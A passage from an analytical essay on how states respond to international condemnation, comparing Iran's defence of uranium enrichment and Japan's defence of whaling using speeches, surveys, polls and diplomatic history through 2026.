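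Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, supreme leader from 1989 until 2026, added scientific progress and state power to the argument. In June 2023 he spoke at an exhibition of nuclear achievements in Tehran. In the parts of the speech that Alfoneh translates in *Intransigence or Camouflage for Concessions?*, Khamenei called the nuclear industry one of the "fundamental and important components of state power" and complained of foreign "bullies" who kept telling Iran, "Don't do this, don't do that!" He said Iranian scientists had succeeded under sanctions and the threat of assassination. In longer excerpts published by the United States Institute of Peace, he called the fear of an Iranian bomb a pretext for holding back the country's scientific progress. When American negotiators demanded an end to enrichment in May 2025, he replied that nobody in Iran was waiting for their permission.

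Khamenei agreed that nuclear weapons are wrong but denied seeking them, which is stigma rejection. He had forbidden them in a religious ruling in 2003, the same year that Iran abandoned an early weapons program, according to American intelligence. But he accepted no norm against enrichment and treated Iran's accusers as the offenders, which is counter-stigmatization. This combination gave Iran an advantage over North Korea, because Iran could be defiant about its centrifuges and still appeal to the treaty.

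In the same speech, Khamenei left room for a deal. "You may want to sign agreements in some areas. That's not a problem," he told the officials, as long as they left the nuclear infrastructure alone. As the title of Alfoneh's article suggests, harsh language can either rule out concessions or prepare the public for them.

### An experiment on sacred values

Ordinary Iranians did not necessarily think about the program in these terms. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,997 Iranians online, a little over half of them living in Iran. They asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and the other 579 about nuclear weapons. Participants chose one of four statements about ending the program. The researchers classed those who said it should not end, however great the benefits, as holding a sacred value, meaning one they would not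 trade for material gain. Fourteen percent of the energy group and 13 percent of the weapons group gave this answer.

Each participant then read one of three imaginary deals. In the plain version, Iran and Israel would both give up their programs and surrender their facilities to the UN. The second version added $40 billion for Iran, and in the third the UN would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated on six-point scales how much they would approve of the deal and how angry it would make the Iranian people.

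Participants who held nuclear energy sacred approved less of the deals with money or a threat attached than of the plain one, and expected more anger over them. Suspicion that the deals were a trick did not explain this. Everyone else rated the versions about equally. It is a little odd that $40 billion had no effect even on people with no principled objection. Perhaps they didn't take the offer seriously.

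In the weapons experiment, the money and threats did not backfire. Participants also saw energy, more than weapons, as something Iran needed to be treated with respect. Dehghani and colleagues concluded that the backfire was specific to energy, which would fit how Iran's leaders glorified centrifuges and called bombs a sin. But only 75 people in the weapons experiment held a sacred value, too few to detect a modest effect. The difference between the two experiments fell just short of statistical significance for anger and far short for approval. The drop in approval in the energy experiment was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it counts only changes in the predicted direction.

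The 14 percent is not a national figure either, because participants were about 30 on average, 83 percent were men, and most had degrees. People with sacred values tended to be more religious, more rural and closer to the regime, so the sample may well have understated their share.

The experiment's main limitation for a theory of stigma is that no version simply condemned Iran, so it can't show that condemnation made the technology sacred. It supports the narrower claim that once people consider a technology sacred, bribes and threats can make them less willing to give it up. *Emerging sacred values in Iran* (2009), an earlier pilot by the same group, proposed that an issue with a short history can become sacred when it touches on identity and sovereignty. That is plausible for a plant few Iranians had heard of before 2002, but leaders can tie an issue to sovereignty even without foreign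 condemnation.

Dehghani and colleagues also noted that, outside the survey, enrichment had grown as sanctions tightened, but a program that was expanding anyway would have produced the same pattern. Their most striking example was a plan for ten new enrichment plants, which Iran's cabinet approved in November 2009, two days after the IAEA's board censured the country for secretly building a plant at Fordow. The timing makes the decision look like a reaction of wounded pride, but the ten plants never went into operation.

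### The 2015 deal: limits without surrender

Iran's government had called its nuclear program non-negotiable, but in July 2015 it agreed to give up most of the program. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium. For fifteen years it was to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also agreed to give inspectors wider access. By January 2016 Iran had shipped nearly all its stockpile abroad and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete, and the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

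The talks had begun to progress once the American government stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether. Under an interim agreement in November 2013, a final deal would include a "mutually defined" enrichment program. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the world had recognized their right to enrich, while Secretary of State John Kerry told Americans that the agreement recognized no such right. The final deal did not resolve this disagreement, so each government could keep giving its own public the account it needed to give.

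The deal spared Iran's pride in other ways. Under its terms, once the limits expired, other governments would treat Iran's program like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons, which in effect set a date for the stigma to end. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had worked on a weapon in a coordinated way before the end of 2003. Its board then closed the investigation, and the Iranian government never had to admit to the work. The Agreed Framework with North Korea had similarly postponed the question of past plutonium production.

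Sanctions could also explain why Iran agreed to a deal. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States cut off banks that handled the payments. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, its currency collapsed, and in 2013 voters elected Rouhani, who promised relief. These conditions would have given any government a strong reason to want a deal. But the sanctions and the American concession on enrichment came within about a year and a half of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

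Pride explains rather well why Iran gave up so much of its nuclear program but insisted on continuing to enrich uranium. The five thousand old-model centrifuges it kept could not fuel even its one power station, so they had almost no commercial value. They did preserve its engineers' skills and a slow route to a bomb, but a government that cared only about that route would have fought harder for its stockpile and its better machines, which mattered more for speed.

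The 2015 nuclear deal suggests that a condemned state may accept severe limits if it doesn't have to renounce the technology or admit guilt. But its accusers then have to make concessions and defend them. American and Israeli critics attacked the deal mainly because it left Iran with centrifuges and because its limits expired, the same features that let Iranian leaders present it as honorable.

### What the American withdrawal changed

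Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. His administration then demanded that Iran stop enriching permanently. Iran kept to the limits for about a year. From mid-2019 it exceeded them step by step. Its officials called each step a reversible response to the other side's failure to keep its commitments, appealing more to what Iran was owed under the deal than to pride in defying condemnation.

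Iran's larger increases in enrichment came soon after attacks. Parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent in December 2020, days after assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran went to 60 percent in April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz. For the tests that distinguish defiance from interest, it matters that Iran's hardening followed attacks and broken promises more closely than it followed condemnation.

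The withdrawal also discredited the Iranians who had argued for compromise. In his 2023 speech, Khamenei said that one achievement of the twenty-year dispute was that Iran had learned not to trust Western promises. The public seems to have drawn a similar but milder lesson. A University of Maryland survey early in Joe Biden's presidency found that the withdrawal had made most Iranians more opposed to concessions that the other side might not return. Even so, in a later poll by the university, apparently from 2021, 63 percent wanted Iran to maintain or increase its cooperation with international inspectors if the United States stayed out of the deal. An honorable way to comply evidently has to last, because a government that accepts limits and is punished anyway will find it much harder to persuade its people to accept them again.

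### What Iranians tell pollsters

The longest series of polls comes from the same university. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) reports on 1,000 telephone interviews from September and October 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. For the first time, a majority (51 percent) wanted Iran to develop both atomic bombs and nuclear power, while 43 percent wanted only nuclear power and 4 percent wanted neither.

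Iranian support for a bomb barely changed between 2009 and March 2023, despite UN sanctions, repeated IAEA censures and the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. It stood at 36 percent in July 2022 and rose slightly by March 2024, during the war in Gaza. It then jumped 6 points to 47 percent in October 2024, after Israel and Iran had struck each other's territory, and reached 51 percent a year later. If condemnation made Iranians want a bomb, support should have risen in the first fourteen years.

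Attitudes to enrichment follow a different pattern. The share who called the nuclear program "very important" was 74 percent in March 2024 and 73 percent after the bombing. Asked about American demands in return for lifting sanctions, 75 percent found a permanent end to enrichment unacceptable and only 4 percent found it acceptable. They were far more flexible about limits:

| Demand in return for lifting sanctions | Acceptable | Depends on the rest of the deal | Unacceptable |
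|---|---|---|---|
| Limits like those of 2015, with an end date | 21% | 56% | 21% |
| The same limits, made permanent | 7% | 33% | 57% |
| A permanent end to enrichment | 4% | 20% | 75% |

The first two rows describe the same restrictions on the same machines, and 36 percent of the public would refuse them outright or not depending only on whether they have an end date. Pride would explain this, since a temporary limit does not mark a country as permanently inferior. Prudence would also explain it, since a country gives up more options by accepting a permanent limit than a temporary one.

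GAMAAN, a research group founded in the Netherlands, got very different results at almost the same time as the telephone poll. It surveys Iranians anonymously through the software they use to get around internet censorship. In September 2025, GAMAAN (2025) found that 47 percent agreed Iran should stop enriching uranium to prevent another war, while 36 percent disagreed, and that 49 percent opposed building nuclear weapons. *Attitudes on Foreign and Military Policies Related to the War* reports that 36 percent strongly agreed with stopping enrichment and 29 percent strongly disagreed.

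Part of the gap comes from the wording. GAMAAN offered people an end to the danger of war, while the Maryland pollsters offered sanctions relief and specified a permanent end to enrichment. The method probably matters too. In *Iran protests 2026*, GAMAAN researchers Maleki and Tamimi Arab argue that telephone and face-to-face polls make Iranians look implausibly loyal to the regime. People may well not want to tell a stranger that the supreme leader is wrong. But GAMAAN's respondents chose to take part, possibly because of their political leanings, and weighting by age or education can't correct for that.

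Gallagher and colleagues partly address the objection that respondents answered out of fear by looking at those who said most Iranians are afraid to voice unpopular opinions, a group that is consistently more critical of the government. Sixty percent of this group still wanted to rebuild or expand the nuclear program, compared with 84 percent of the whole sample. Attachment to the program therefore probably extends well beyond the regime's supporters, though less far than the headline figures imply.

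### Two wars and the debate over leaving the treaty

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the government responded the same day by announcing another enrichment plant. Israel attacked the next morning. American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 22, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Parliament then voted to keep inspectors out until the country's security council was satisfied that nuclear sites and scientists would be safe. In the Maryland poll that autumn, 67 percent favored this law. The question differed from the one about inspectors in 2021, but public opinion had clearly changed.

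The second war was much larger. American and Israeli forces attacked on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei the same day. Sputnik's *Tehran Has Made No New Decision on Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) reports that the two sides signed a ceasefire memorandum in mid-June and then exchanged attacks again. An Associated Press report in November still described Iran as at war and referred to Khamenei as the late supreme leader. Alfoneh describes those who took over as a collective leadership. Khamenei's death matters to the weapons question because the religious ban on the bomb was his own ruling, and a successor could replace it.

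During the autumn, calls to leave the NPT moved from individual politicians to a senior state body. On September 9 the IAEA voted to refer Iran's alleged violations to the Security Council. Ten days later Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran still avoided building weapons but might leave the treaty, according to *Iran's nuclear doctrine not changed, but NPT withdrawal possible* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Its report the next day, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), covers a bill to withdraw.

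On November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, joined in. It called reviewing a possible withdrawal from the nuclear treaty, along with Iran's military doctrine, an "unavoidable necessity", but did not call for withdrawal itself, according to the Associated Press report carried in Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The decision belongs to the Supreme National Security Council, and the supreme leader has the final say. Shortly before the assembly's statement, Rezaei had said that no one had decided to change the nuclear doctrine. As of November 23, the head of parliament's national security committee was promising to pass an exit law quickly once the leadership asked for one, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

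Rezaei also claimed that about 70 percent of Iranians wanted the doctrine changed, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Rezaei* (2026). No independent poll supports this. In GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and 39-Day War* (2026), a survey of 31,450 people in June, 59 percent opposed building nuclear weapons, and about 60 percent were satisfied that the war had weakened the Islamic Republic. Among people willing to answer GAMAAN, a far heavier attack does not seem to have made the bomb more popular, though the weapons question was not identical to the previous autumn's.

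### Does bombing leave anything for stigma to explain?

Fear of attack might be enough to explain why Iran would want a bomb. Foreign air forces have bombed the country twice in nine months and killed its leader, and a government in that position has reason to want a deterrent, whether or not its pride is injured. Public support for a bomb stayed flat through years of condemnation and rose when the attacks came. In the Maryland poll, 72 percent of respondents said the 2025 war had shown that Iran could not depend on international law and must arm itself much better.

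The calls to leave the NPT rest on the same reasoning. In *Iran's Assembly of Experts Calls for Review of NPT Withdrawal*, Diao and Shadati (2026) report for the Chinese agency Xinhua that the assembly cited repeated threats against Iran's nuclear capabilities and the failure of the responsible international bodies. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had said he still had one or two targets to "deal with", including an underground nuclear site. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), an opinion article, likewise cites attacks on nuclear sites and a loss of confidence in international safeguards.

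But bombing can't explain Iran's attachment to enrichment. The government was refusing to give up enrichment twenty years before the first American bomb fell on Natanz, and the public thought the program about as important before the strikes as after them. The Maryland poll also asked about a regional consortium whose members would renounce nuclear weapons and share enrichment plants under joint inspection. Seventy percent of respondents supported joining it, as did 56 percent of those who wanted Iran to have the bomb. Many Iranians, it seems, would give up the bomb before they would give up enrichment, which is the reverse of what we would expect if their motive were purely military. The pollsters suspect that some people had endorsed the bomb as a bargaining chip for keeping enrichment.

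Iranian officials also still respond to condemnation itself. They dismissed the September referral as a "political tool". In November, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the UN and the IAEA to demand that they condemn an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the nuclear program. His appeal to them for a verdict against Washington suggests that Iran's leadership still cares about the audience of normals.

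The security and stigma explanations are more useful if they cover different things. Security accounts for the growing demand for a bomb since 2023 and for most of the NPT debate. Stigma, along with the leadership's long effort to make centrifuges a matter of sovereignty, helps explain why Iran would accept severe limits on enrichment but refuse to end it. One could also treat the bombing itself as stigma, since nobody bombs the enrichment plants of states in good standing, but then every war would count as stigma and the theory would explain nothing.

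Wounded pride and fear should both have pushed Iran toward the bomb by now, so neither easily explains why its officials say the doctrine against nuclear weapons stands. They may mean it, or they may be waiting, because a dash for a weapon from damaged plants under close foreign surveillance could provoke new airstrikes before the weapon was finished. A lasting ceasefire would give better evidence of the motive than any speech. As the threat receded, support for the bomb should fall back toward its 2022 level if fear was driving it, and Iranians should still refuse to give up enrichment if that is the real national symbol.

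## Japan: whaling defended as culture under foreign pressure

Japan is a rich democracy, and most of the governments that condemn its whaling are friendly to it. The United States, for years the most powerful of these critics, is also its military protector. Nobody has threatened to attack Japan over whaling, and whaling has no value as a deterrent. The trade was also already small when the condemnation became serious. So neither security nor the needs of the national economy can explain why Japan kept whaling for decades after most other countries had stopped. The remaining possible explanations are injured pride, a sincere belief that the critics are wrong, and the interests of the few officials and firms that depend on whaling.

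### A "small issue" in 1982

Whaling nations founded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to conserve whales so that the industry could go on hunting them. By 1982 its members included many countries that had never hunted whales, and that year the IWC voted 25 to 7 to halt all commercial whaling from 1986. The official reason was uncertainty about how many whales were left, and the members promised to reconsider by 1990.

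Japan lodged a formal objection, which would have exempted it from the ban. Its response was otherwise mild, according to *The roles of activist NGOs* (Sakaguchi, 2013). The minister responsible for fisheries said the government was only reserving its position. The next government, under Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone, called whaling a "small issue", not worth a quarrel with Washington, and even considered giving up research whaling. Voters took little interest. Whale had fallen from 26.7 percent of the meat eaten in Japan in 1960 to 3.5 percent in 1975.

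The United States then used Japan's fishing in American waters as leverage. Under an American law of 1979, a country that undermined an international fishery agreement could lose its right to fish there. Those waters were worth 130 billion yen a year to Japan, while its whaling was worth 13.7 billion. Miyaoka (2002), in *Counterproductive Pressure on Japan's Scientific Whaling*, puts whaling at 11 billion yen and says it employed 1,300 people, against 12,000 in the American fishery. Japan agreed to withdraw its objection in return for a two-year delay. The head of its Fisheries Agency called the negotiation "outrageous". American campaigners thought the deal too generous and sued to have the sanctions imposed anyway, but lost five to four in the Supreme Court in June 1986.

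Japan still lost the fishing rights it had complied to keep. American fishermen wanted the waters for themselves, and Japan's allocation fell from 1,158,000 tons in 1984 to 104,000 in 1987 and to zero in 1988. Miyaoka reports that the Japanese felt betrayed. Iran had a similar experience after 2018, when it lost the benefits it had complied to keep.

This episode supports a theory of wounded pride less well than it appears to, because the United States had also given up its best threat. In January 1988 the US commerce secretary warned that Japan would lose its fishing rights if it continued whaling for research, but by then it had almost none left. A second law allowed the president to ban imports of Japanese fish. American officials took the first formal step toward a ban in 1988, 1995 and 2000, but no president imposed one. Japan bought about seven times as much American fish as it sold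 to the United States, so it could have retaliated. A government that felt no resentment would also have given way in 1985 and held out after 1988. It is harder to explain why Japan thought such a small industry was worth the trouble.

### Research whaling, the World Court and the exit

Under the 1946 whaling convention, each member may license its citizens to kill whales for research, and the meat should not go to waste. Japan decided to use this clause on March 13, 1987, a day before its fleet caught its last commercial minke whale in the Antarctic. That year both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, voted unanimously to ask for as much scientific whaling as possible.

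The fleet killed 273 Antarctic minke whales in the first season. Sakaguchi gives 440 for 1995 and 935 for 2005. The 1995 figure is probably an upper limit rather than an actual catch, since Miyaoka gives the target at the time as 400, plus or minus 10 percent. The same may be true of the 2005 figure. Either way, the program grew severalfold while the IWC repeatedly passed resolutions against it. Japan also began a second hunt in the North Pacific in 1994 and later extended it to larger species.

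Japanese officials had a real grievance during these years. By 1991 the IWC's own scientists had agreed on an estimate of about 760,000 minke whales in the Antarctic, which answered the original objection about scientific uncertainty, at least for that species. The IWC kept the ban anyway, and the American and British governments began to say openly that they opposed whaling on ethical grounds. Miyaoka stresses that it looked odd in Tokyo for people who had complained of uncertainty to oppose research meant to reduce it. But much of that research could have been done without killing whales, though scientists disagreed about how much.

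Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over its Antarctic whaling program. In March 2014 the court ruled that the program did not qualify as scientific research, partly because it had produced too little science for the number of whales killed, and ordered Japan to stop it. Japan accepted the ruling and cancelled the next season's hunt. Its ships returned in December 2015 under a new plan that allowed 333 minke whales a year, compared with 1,035 whales under the old one.

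In September 2018 the IWC voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to make sustainable whaling part of its work again. On December 26 Japan announced that it would leave the commission. The withdrawal took effect on June 30, 2019, and commercial whaling in Japan's own waters began the next day.

Japan is still whaling in 2026. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026* sets limits of 153 Bryde's whales, 145 minke, 58 fin and 56 sei, or 412 in all. Fin whales, the second-largest species, were added to the list in 2024. In its statement *Australia opposes all forms of commercial whaling*, the Australian government said it was "deeply disappointed". Yoshimasa Hayashi, then chief cabinet secretary, defended the addition on grounds of science and traditional food culture, according to ThePrint. As agriculture minister in 2013, he had called criticism of whaling "a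 cultural attack". The IWC's ban also remains. At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, supporters of whaling dropped a resolution that would have opened a path to ending the ban, as Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports.

### Whaling as a mark of being Japanese

Foreign pressure, known in Japanese as *gaiatsu*, has often worked on Japan. It helped to open the country's markets and to win official recognition for the indigenous Ainu. Burgess (2016), in *Killing the Practice of Whale Hunting*, argues that it failed with whaling because supporters of whaling reacted to foreign criticism by no longer presenting whaling as a question of conservation and making it a mark of "Japanese-ness". After that, anyone who criticized whaling seemed to be attacking the Japanese, and further pressure only increased nationalism.

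As early as 1989, Junichiro Okamoto, a Fisheries Agency official, said that the more foreigners made whaling a racial or moral issue, the less willing the Japanese would be to accept their demands, and that whaling had become "a matter of international pride". Burgess also describes a march against whale and dolphin hunting in Tokyo in November 2012. A Japanese group organized it and more than half the marchers were Japanese, but counter-protesters treated it as the work of Sea Shepherd, an American group whose boats harassed the whaling fleet. One of them carried a placard equating the end of whaling with killing the Japanese people. This reaction matters for policy because it means Japanese citizens who oppose whaling risk being called disloyal.

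To explain why whale meat became a national symbol, Burgess borrows a suggestion from the anthropologists Arne Kalland and Brian Moeran, who observed that postwar Japan had few national symbols that all its people could accept. Whale meat was harmless compared with the symbols of the empire, and it set the Japanese apart because few other peoples ate it.

Miyaoka puts more weight on legitimacy, arguing that officials rejected the pressure because they thought the law supported them and the critics did not speak for the world. The IWC's first resolution against research whaling passed with 16 votes, when there were about 160 countries. Officials also remembered insults. At the 1978 meeting activists poured red ink over a Japanese delegate, and the next year others burned a Japanese flag outside. Japan's former IWC commissioner, Kazuo Shima, called the dispute a confrontation between "the meat-eating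 race and the fish-eating race".

Japan's government, like Iran's, combined stigma rejection with counter-stigmatization. It denied having broken the norm of conservation and accused its critics of cultural imperialism. Miyaoka's evidence for the officials' motives is limited, because much of it comes from their own statements and from interviews at the Fisheries Agency and the whaling association, where people had good reason to say they were defending a principle rather than their budgets.

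Michal Kolmaš, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Shaming Fails*, thinks the style of the pressure decided the outcome. He distinguishes "soft" shaming, such as diplomatic notes and criticism inside the IWC, from "hard" shaming, such as protests in whaling towns and attacks on ships. Sea Shepherd alone ran eleven campaigns against the fleet between 2002 and 2017. Kolmaš argues that soft shaming influenced Japanese policy before the moratorium and that hard shaming later had no effect or made matters worse. But the biggest success of the earlier period was Japan withdrawing its objection, which it did after the United States threatened its fishing rights, and that threat was not soft pressure. The comparison may show only that sanctions worked while the United States could still impose them.

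### How old is the tradition?

Organized whaling in Japan goes back at least four centuries. Hunters in Taiji, a small town on the Kii peninsula, formed a whaling group in 1606, and from 1675 they trapped whales in large nets. Only some coastal communities whaled this way, and by the late nineteenth century net whaling was dying out. The industry that the moratorium stopped had different origins. Japanese companies adopted Norwegian explosive harpoons around 1900 and sent factory ships to the Antarctic from 1934. Hiroyuki Watanabe, a scholar Burgess relies on, calls the old and new kinds of whaling "completely different". Some coastal residents fought the new industry when it arrived, and in 1911 rioters burned down a whaling station at Same in northern Japan.

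The national habit of eating whale is newer still. Companies had promoted the meat since the late nineteenth century, but most Japanese began to eat it regularly only after 1946, when the American occupation authorities let the fleets return to the Antarctic to relieve food shortages. Supply reached about 200,000 tons a year in the early 1960s and fell to 1,000 tons by 1989. Whale was a common food nationwide for about a generation. The United States, which had helped make it one, later pressed Japan to give it up.

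According to Kolmaš, the cultural argument became prominent only from the late 1980s. This timing fits Burgess's account, because the argument followed the pressure. But the argument also had a practical use. The moratorium exempted "aboriginal subsistence" whaling, and in 1986 Japan's delegates began to argue that the country's small coastal whalers deserved a similar exemption. Holm (2019), in *After Withdrawal from the IWC*, writes that an international team of social scientists then visited the whaling ports and reported that four of them shared a distinctive "whaling culture". The IWC was not persuaded, but the phrase "whaling town" caught on in Japan.

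Some of the towns enthusiastically embraced a whaling identity. Visitors to Wadaura, near Tokyo, see a blue whale skeleton at the station, although nobody there ever hunted blue whales. Kushiro, which has a very short whaling history, calls itself a "new whaling town" and holds an annual whale festival. In Abashiri, one of the original four towns, a resident told Holm that outsiders had called it a whaling town only because it had a whaling station at the time.

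People's feelings about whaling can still be sincere. Many older Japanese ate whale at school, and families in Taiji can point to ancestors who hunted whales. But the idea that whaling belongs to the whole nation is recent, and it took no more than a few decades to establish.

### Did condemnation make whaling popular?

Sakaguchi thinks it did. He contrasts the public's indifference in the early 1980s with a poll he dates to 2000, in which 75.4 percent supported whaling and 9.9 percent opposed it. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the scientific hunts, dates the poll to 2001 and says that the Cabinet Office asked about "sustainable whaling based on scientific evidence". That wording probably increased support, since few people would object to any industry described that way.

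Other polls from those years gave quite different results. Ipsos' *Majority of Japanese Public Does Not Support Whaling or Consume Whale Meat* reports a survey for two campaign groups in which 11 percent supported whaling, 14 percent opposed it, and 55 percent were neutral or had no opinion. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun, which had less stake in the result, found 47 percent in favor and more than a third opposed in 2002, according to a campaigners' press release on Scoop (2002).

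The few comparisons over time do not show support growing. In the Asahi's 1993 poll, 53 percent had been in favor, and a 1991 survey cited by Miyaoka also found 53 percent for scientific whaling, with 43 percent against. The World Court's ruling was probably the most authoritative condemnation of Japan's whaling. In April 2014, within weeks of the ruling, a poll cited by Burgess found that 45.5 percent wanted whaling to continue, down 11.7 points from June 2013. That figure should have risen if condemnation reliably provoked the public, though a court may provoke people less than activists on boats do.

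Ishii's *Shouting at Japan won't stop Antarctic whaling* describes Japanese opinion better, calling most Japanese "anti-anti-whaling". They care little for whaling but dislike giving in to its critics. That would explain why, in AFP's *Sixty percent of Japanese support whale hunt* (2014), 60 percent backed the whaling program but only 14 percent ate whale meat. It also fits *Whaling awareness survey reveals that Japanese are turning away from whale meat*, by the Japanese conservation group JWCS, in which more opponents of a whaling ban wanted to preserve Japanese culture than liked the meat. Slightly more people in that survey would have accepted a ban than opposed it, so the attachment cannot be very deep.

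Most people have also not noticed paying for it. In Greenpeace's *Opinion Poll on Research Whaling*, 87 percent of respondents did not know that the government subsidized the hunts. Until 2026, the loudest critics were mostly friendly countries. That July, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, attacked Japan's whaling in *Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* (2026). Telling some poll respondents about Australia's criticism and others about China's would show whether a rival's condemnation provokes more defiance.

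### The Fisheries Agency's reasons

A plainer explanation for Japan's resistance is that the Fisheries Agency runs whaling policy and would lose money and influence if whaling ended. Burgess accepts much of this. He writes that the agency built whaling into a symbol of culture and sovereignty to protect its own interests. He also cites Midori Kagawa-Fox, who describes a "whaling iron triangle" of the agency, the Institute of Cetacean Research and the fishing industry's national association.

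The budget figures support her. The first season of scientific whaling cost 1.7 billion yen, of which meat sales covered 1.3 billion and the government 350 million. By 2017, according to Ishii, the Antarctic program was receiving about ten times as much money as it had at the start. Protest helped raise the sum. After the tsunami of March 2011, the institute received 2.28 billion yen from the reconstruction fund, largely to protect the fleet against Sea Shepherd. Meanwhile, the whaling company in Ayukawa, a port the tsunami had flattened, rebuilt its station with its own money. A government concerned mainly with traditional whaling communities would presumably have helped Ayukawa first.

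Miyaoka objects that the whaling lobby was too weak to dictate policy. The industry employed 930 people in 1987, and one of the large fishing companies behind it later sold its shares. This is a good argument against blaming the industry but a weaker one against blaming the agency, which could find a small, dependent industry convenient. Miyaoka himself interviewed a former journalist who believed the government deliberately used foreign pressure to stir up nationalism.

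The agency still needed politicians and taxpayers to tolerate the expense, so foreign attacks could help its budget only if they annoyed people outside the agency, who earned nothing from whaling. Not much annoyance was needed, since Kolmaš puts the subsidy at around $10 million a year, which few politicians in a rich country would fight over. Bureaucratic interest explains rather well who kept the issue alive and why the program grew, while stigma helps explain why hardly anyone in the Diet objected.

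### What Japan gave up by leaving

Leaving the IWC ended the hunt that foreigners hated most, even though it looked like pure defiance. Outside the convention, Japan could no longer claim the right to kill whales for research on the high seas. Komatsu (2019), in *Hard Truths About Commercial Whaling in Japan*, adds that the government confined whaling to Japan's own waters because it feared lawsuits under the law of the sea. Komatsu, who had worked on whaling at the Fisheries Agency, regarded the exit as a defeat. The total quota fell to 227 whales from a peak of 1,454. The subsidy for 2019 was 5.7 billion yen, and he expected the catch to earn about 1 billion. Japanese ships still go to the Antarctic, but the Institute of Cetacean Research's *Completion of Japanese Abundance and Stock-structure Surveys in the Antarctic* (2026) describes voyages that count, tag and sample whales without killing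 them.

A scientist who worked with the institute told Holm that ending the Antarctic hunt was a way to limit the damage to Japan's reputation by giving critics what they most wanted. If so, the government still cared what the normals thought even as it withdrew. Holm himself calls the exit opportunistic. Other Western governments were leaving international agreements at the time, and Japan could end an expensive program while appearing to stand firm. The ruling party's secretary-general, Toshihiro Nikai, represented the district that includes Taiji and had worked for years to restore commercial whaling.

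About forty people still worked in coastal whaling, many of them past retirement age. Holm found that the decision had surprised many locals, who doubted that the industry could recover. Weak demand gave them reason for doubt. In August 2026, Japan's whaling factory ship called at the port of Hakata to try to persuade more people to eat whale meat, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026).

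Like Iran in 2015, Japan kept the right it had insisted on and gave up most of the activity. It might have done so earlier, with the IWC's consent. In a 2010 draft deal, which Komatsu says the American and Japanese governments wrote together, Japan offered to cut its quota from 1,454 to 427 and give up its research permits in exchange for an eventual end to the moratorium. Conservationists opposed the deal and it failed. Morikawa (2020), in a political history of the withdrawal published by JWCS, argues that Japan provoked its opponents and left itself cornered by expanding the research hunts and recruiting friendly states to the IWC. On that view, both sides hardened their positions in response to pressure.

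### Dolphins and landmines

The dispute over dolphin hunting in Taiji shows that Japanese institutions can give way even when critics attack something that defenders call tradition. Each year fishermen in Taiji bang metal poles in the water to drive dolphins into a cove, where they kill some and sell others to aquariums. In April 2015 the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums suspended its Japanese member association over these purchases. Defenders of the hunt used the same arguments as defenders of whaling, and the newspaper Yomiuri complained in an editorial of disregard for "a fishing culture unique to Japan". But in May the Japanese association banned its members from buying the dolphins.

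The aquarium dispute differed from whaling mainly because the zoo and aquarium association had to decide, not the Fisheries Agency. The association needed the approval of its own profession, and Japanese zoos would have lost access to the rare animals they borrow from abroad for breeding if it had refused the demand. The demand was also narrow, since the aquariums had to stop buying dolphins but nobody asked them to condemn the hunt. The fishermen conceded nothing. News On Japan's *About 200 Dolphins Captured as Taiji Hunting Season Begins* reports that they caught about 200 dolphins in the first hunt when the season opened on September 1, 2026.

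The Japanese government hesitated over the international treaty banning landmines, but gave in to pressure and ratified it in 1998, even though the United States opposed the ban. Burgess credits Japanese campaign groups, which had won wide public interest, and concludes that foreign pressure works when a strong domestic group wants the same thing. Japan had no strong group opposing whaling. In 1993 Greenpeace had 760 members in Japan, compared with 2.3 million in the United States.

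The stigma may partly explain the lack of domestic allies, because few people want to join a cause that their neighbors call anti-Japanese. The landmine campaign did not have this problem. The treaty imposed the same obligations on every country that signed it, so Japan could ratify it without admitting special guilt. The whaling moratorium also formally applied to everyone, but most of the countries that voted for it had no whaling industry to give up. Material stakes cannot explain the difference, since landmines had a military use and whale meat was hard to sell.

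## States that gave up what was condemned: whaling nations, South Africa and Libya

North Korea, Iran and Japan all held on to what other states condemned, so their histories alone cannot show what causes defiance. Their leaders were proud and had real grievances against their accusers. But if leaders who gave way were just as proud and had just as many grievances, something else must explain why these three states did not.

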